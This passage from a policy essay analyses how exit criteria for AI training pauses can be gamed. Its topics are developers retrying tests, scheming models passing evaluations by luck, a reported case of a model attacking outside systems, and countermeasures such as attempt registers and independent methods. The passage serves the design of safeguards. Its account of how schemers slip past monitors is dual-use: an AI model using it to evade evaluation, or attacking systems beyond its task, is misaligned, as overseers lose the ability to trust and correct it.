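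OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems outside its task. OpenAI found no attacks, while the institute found them in 29.2 percent of runs. If a criterion required only "a recognised test of unauthorised hacking", a developer could meet it by choosing OpenAI's test, and might sincerely consider that test the better one.

Suppose a test wrongly passes a scheming model 5 percent of the time, and the developer is allowed to repeat it. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the model passes at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

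| Attempts | Chance that a schemer passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

To keep the chance of passing a schemer at 5 percent over 20 attempts, the test could pass no more than about 0.26 percent of schemers per attempt, which would make it almost 20 times as strict.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose honest models pass 90 percent of the time and schemers pass 5 percent of the time. A pass on the first attempt then lowers the probability of scheming from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. If the developer allows up to 20 attempts and reports only that the model passed, the probability falls to about 6.7 percent, because nearly every honest model and most schemers would have passed by then.

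Repeated attempts at a test are independent only if something changes between them. If a given schemer always passes or always fails, repeating the identical test doesn't make it more likely to pass. Changing the model version, the questions or the evaluator can. Developers have innocent reasons for changing all of these, so a judge who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the developer fixed the model or it passed by chance.

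Companies can also game pace rules. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use computing outside the audited total or misclassify capabilities research, and they note that both can happen without deliberate deception. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under strong pressure to cheat.

### Designs that resist both dangers

Most protections against gaming also make a criterion harder for an honest developer to meet, so the details matter.

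Secret tests stop a developer from training its model on the questions or choosing the version that answers them best. But a developer that fails a secret test may not learn what went wrong, and cannot easily show that the test was faulty. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to plan, which was part of the reason for writing criteria early. A judge could publish the kinds of behaviour it will test and the pass mark, and keep the individual scenarios secret until it retires them. It would then need a steady supply of new scenarios to replace the ones it discloses.

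A register of attempts addresses the retry problem. Before each test, the developer records the model version, the test and the result it would count as a pass, and it can't delete the entry afterwards. In the earlier example, the one pass in 20 attempts would look reassuring if the developer reported it alone. The register also shows the 19 failures, which are overwhelming evidence against the model because an honest model that passes 90 percent of the time would almost never fail that often. A rule requiring 16 passes in 20 would clear about 96 percent of honest models and, if the attempts were independent, almost no schemers.

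A register can discourage useful testing, because every test is another chance to record a failure. Letting developers run unrecorded trials would solve that problem but also let them keep trying until a version passed. It would be better to record every trial and have the judge ask developers to explain failures, without treating each one as a veto. The register also needs a penalty for omissions. Dean and Larsen suggest putting their computing reports into financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal liability, and a developer could publish its register the same way.

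Requiring several independent kinds of evidence makes it much less likely that a scheming model will pass by luck. OpenAI combines fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. Suppose each method would pass 5 percent of schemers. If their errors were independent, only 1 schemer in 8,000 would pass all three, and a schemer given 20 attempts would have a 0.25 percent chance of passing all three at least once. But if honest models pass each method 90 percent of the time, 27 percent of them would fail at least one.

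As with repeated tests, using several methods helps less if they share a blind spot, so evaluators should check how many of the model organisms that evade one method also evade the others. A fourth method with the same blind spot would add false holds without catching more scheming models.

Most of the outdated rules described earlier had a sound purpose but measured it poorly. A criterion could fix in advance what must be shown, how much risk is acceptable and who decides, while letting the tests change with the science. When a model comes close to passing a test of AI research ability, Forethought suggests replacing the test with a harder one. It must still be very implausible that a model that fails the new test could triple the pace of software progress.

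Revising a criterion can reopen the arguments that setting it early was meant to prevent. A developer will propose easier tests, and opponents of a restart can always ask for one more. Both sides would be restrained by a rule that a new test must catch more model organisms (models deliberately trained to scheme) than the old one, without failing more models known to be harmless. New tests should normally apply only to models whose review has not yet begun. But if researchers discover that a schemer could easily pass the old test, its result should stop counting, even though this may prolong a pause through no fault of the developer.

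If only an outside body could amend the exit criteria, a company could not rewrite them during a pause. Developers have already dropped or loosened promises to pause after rivals did not match them. Even Forethought's proposal lets a developer exceed its speed limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor, or write a new policy with a higher limit. But an outside body might be slow to correct a real mistake, and political pressure could lead it to loosen or tighten the criteria.

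The body could tighten a criterion at once if someone found a serious gap, but loosen it only after, say, 60 days' notice and a published explanation. This would make mistaken restarts less likely but unnecessary pauses longer, which is a reasonable trade-off when the harm may be irreversible. A tightened criterion could lapse after six months unless the body confirmed it, so that an emergency measure did not become permanent by neglect.

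Any of these designs can still end without a decision if an evaluator declines to give a verdict or the judges disagree. If the pause continues automatically, a judge who fears blame can prolong it indefinitely by never ruling, but if training resumes automatically, a developer can restart without approval by supplying its evidence slowly. The default could instead depend on who is responsible for the delay. The pause would continue while the developer still had evidence to supply. Once it had supplied everything, the judge would have a fixed time to rule, and a second judge would take over if the first missed the deadline.

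If the second judge could not decide either, the criterion might allow a small further step under a compute cap, provided that tested containment kept the risk within the public body's limit. This would keep some pauses from lasting indefinitely but would also let some scheming models through to the next stage of training. If containment did not meet the limit, the pause would continue. The criterion should include this condition from the start so that nobody mistakes it for a promise that the pause will end.
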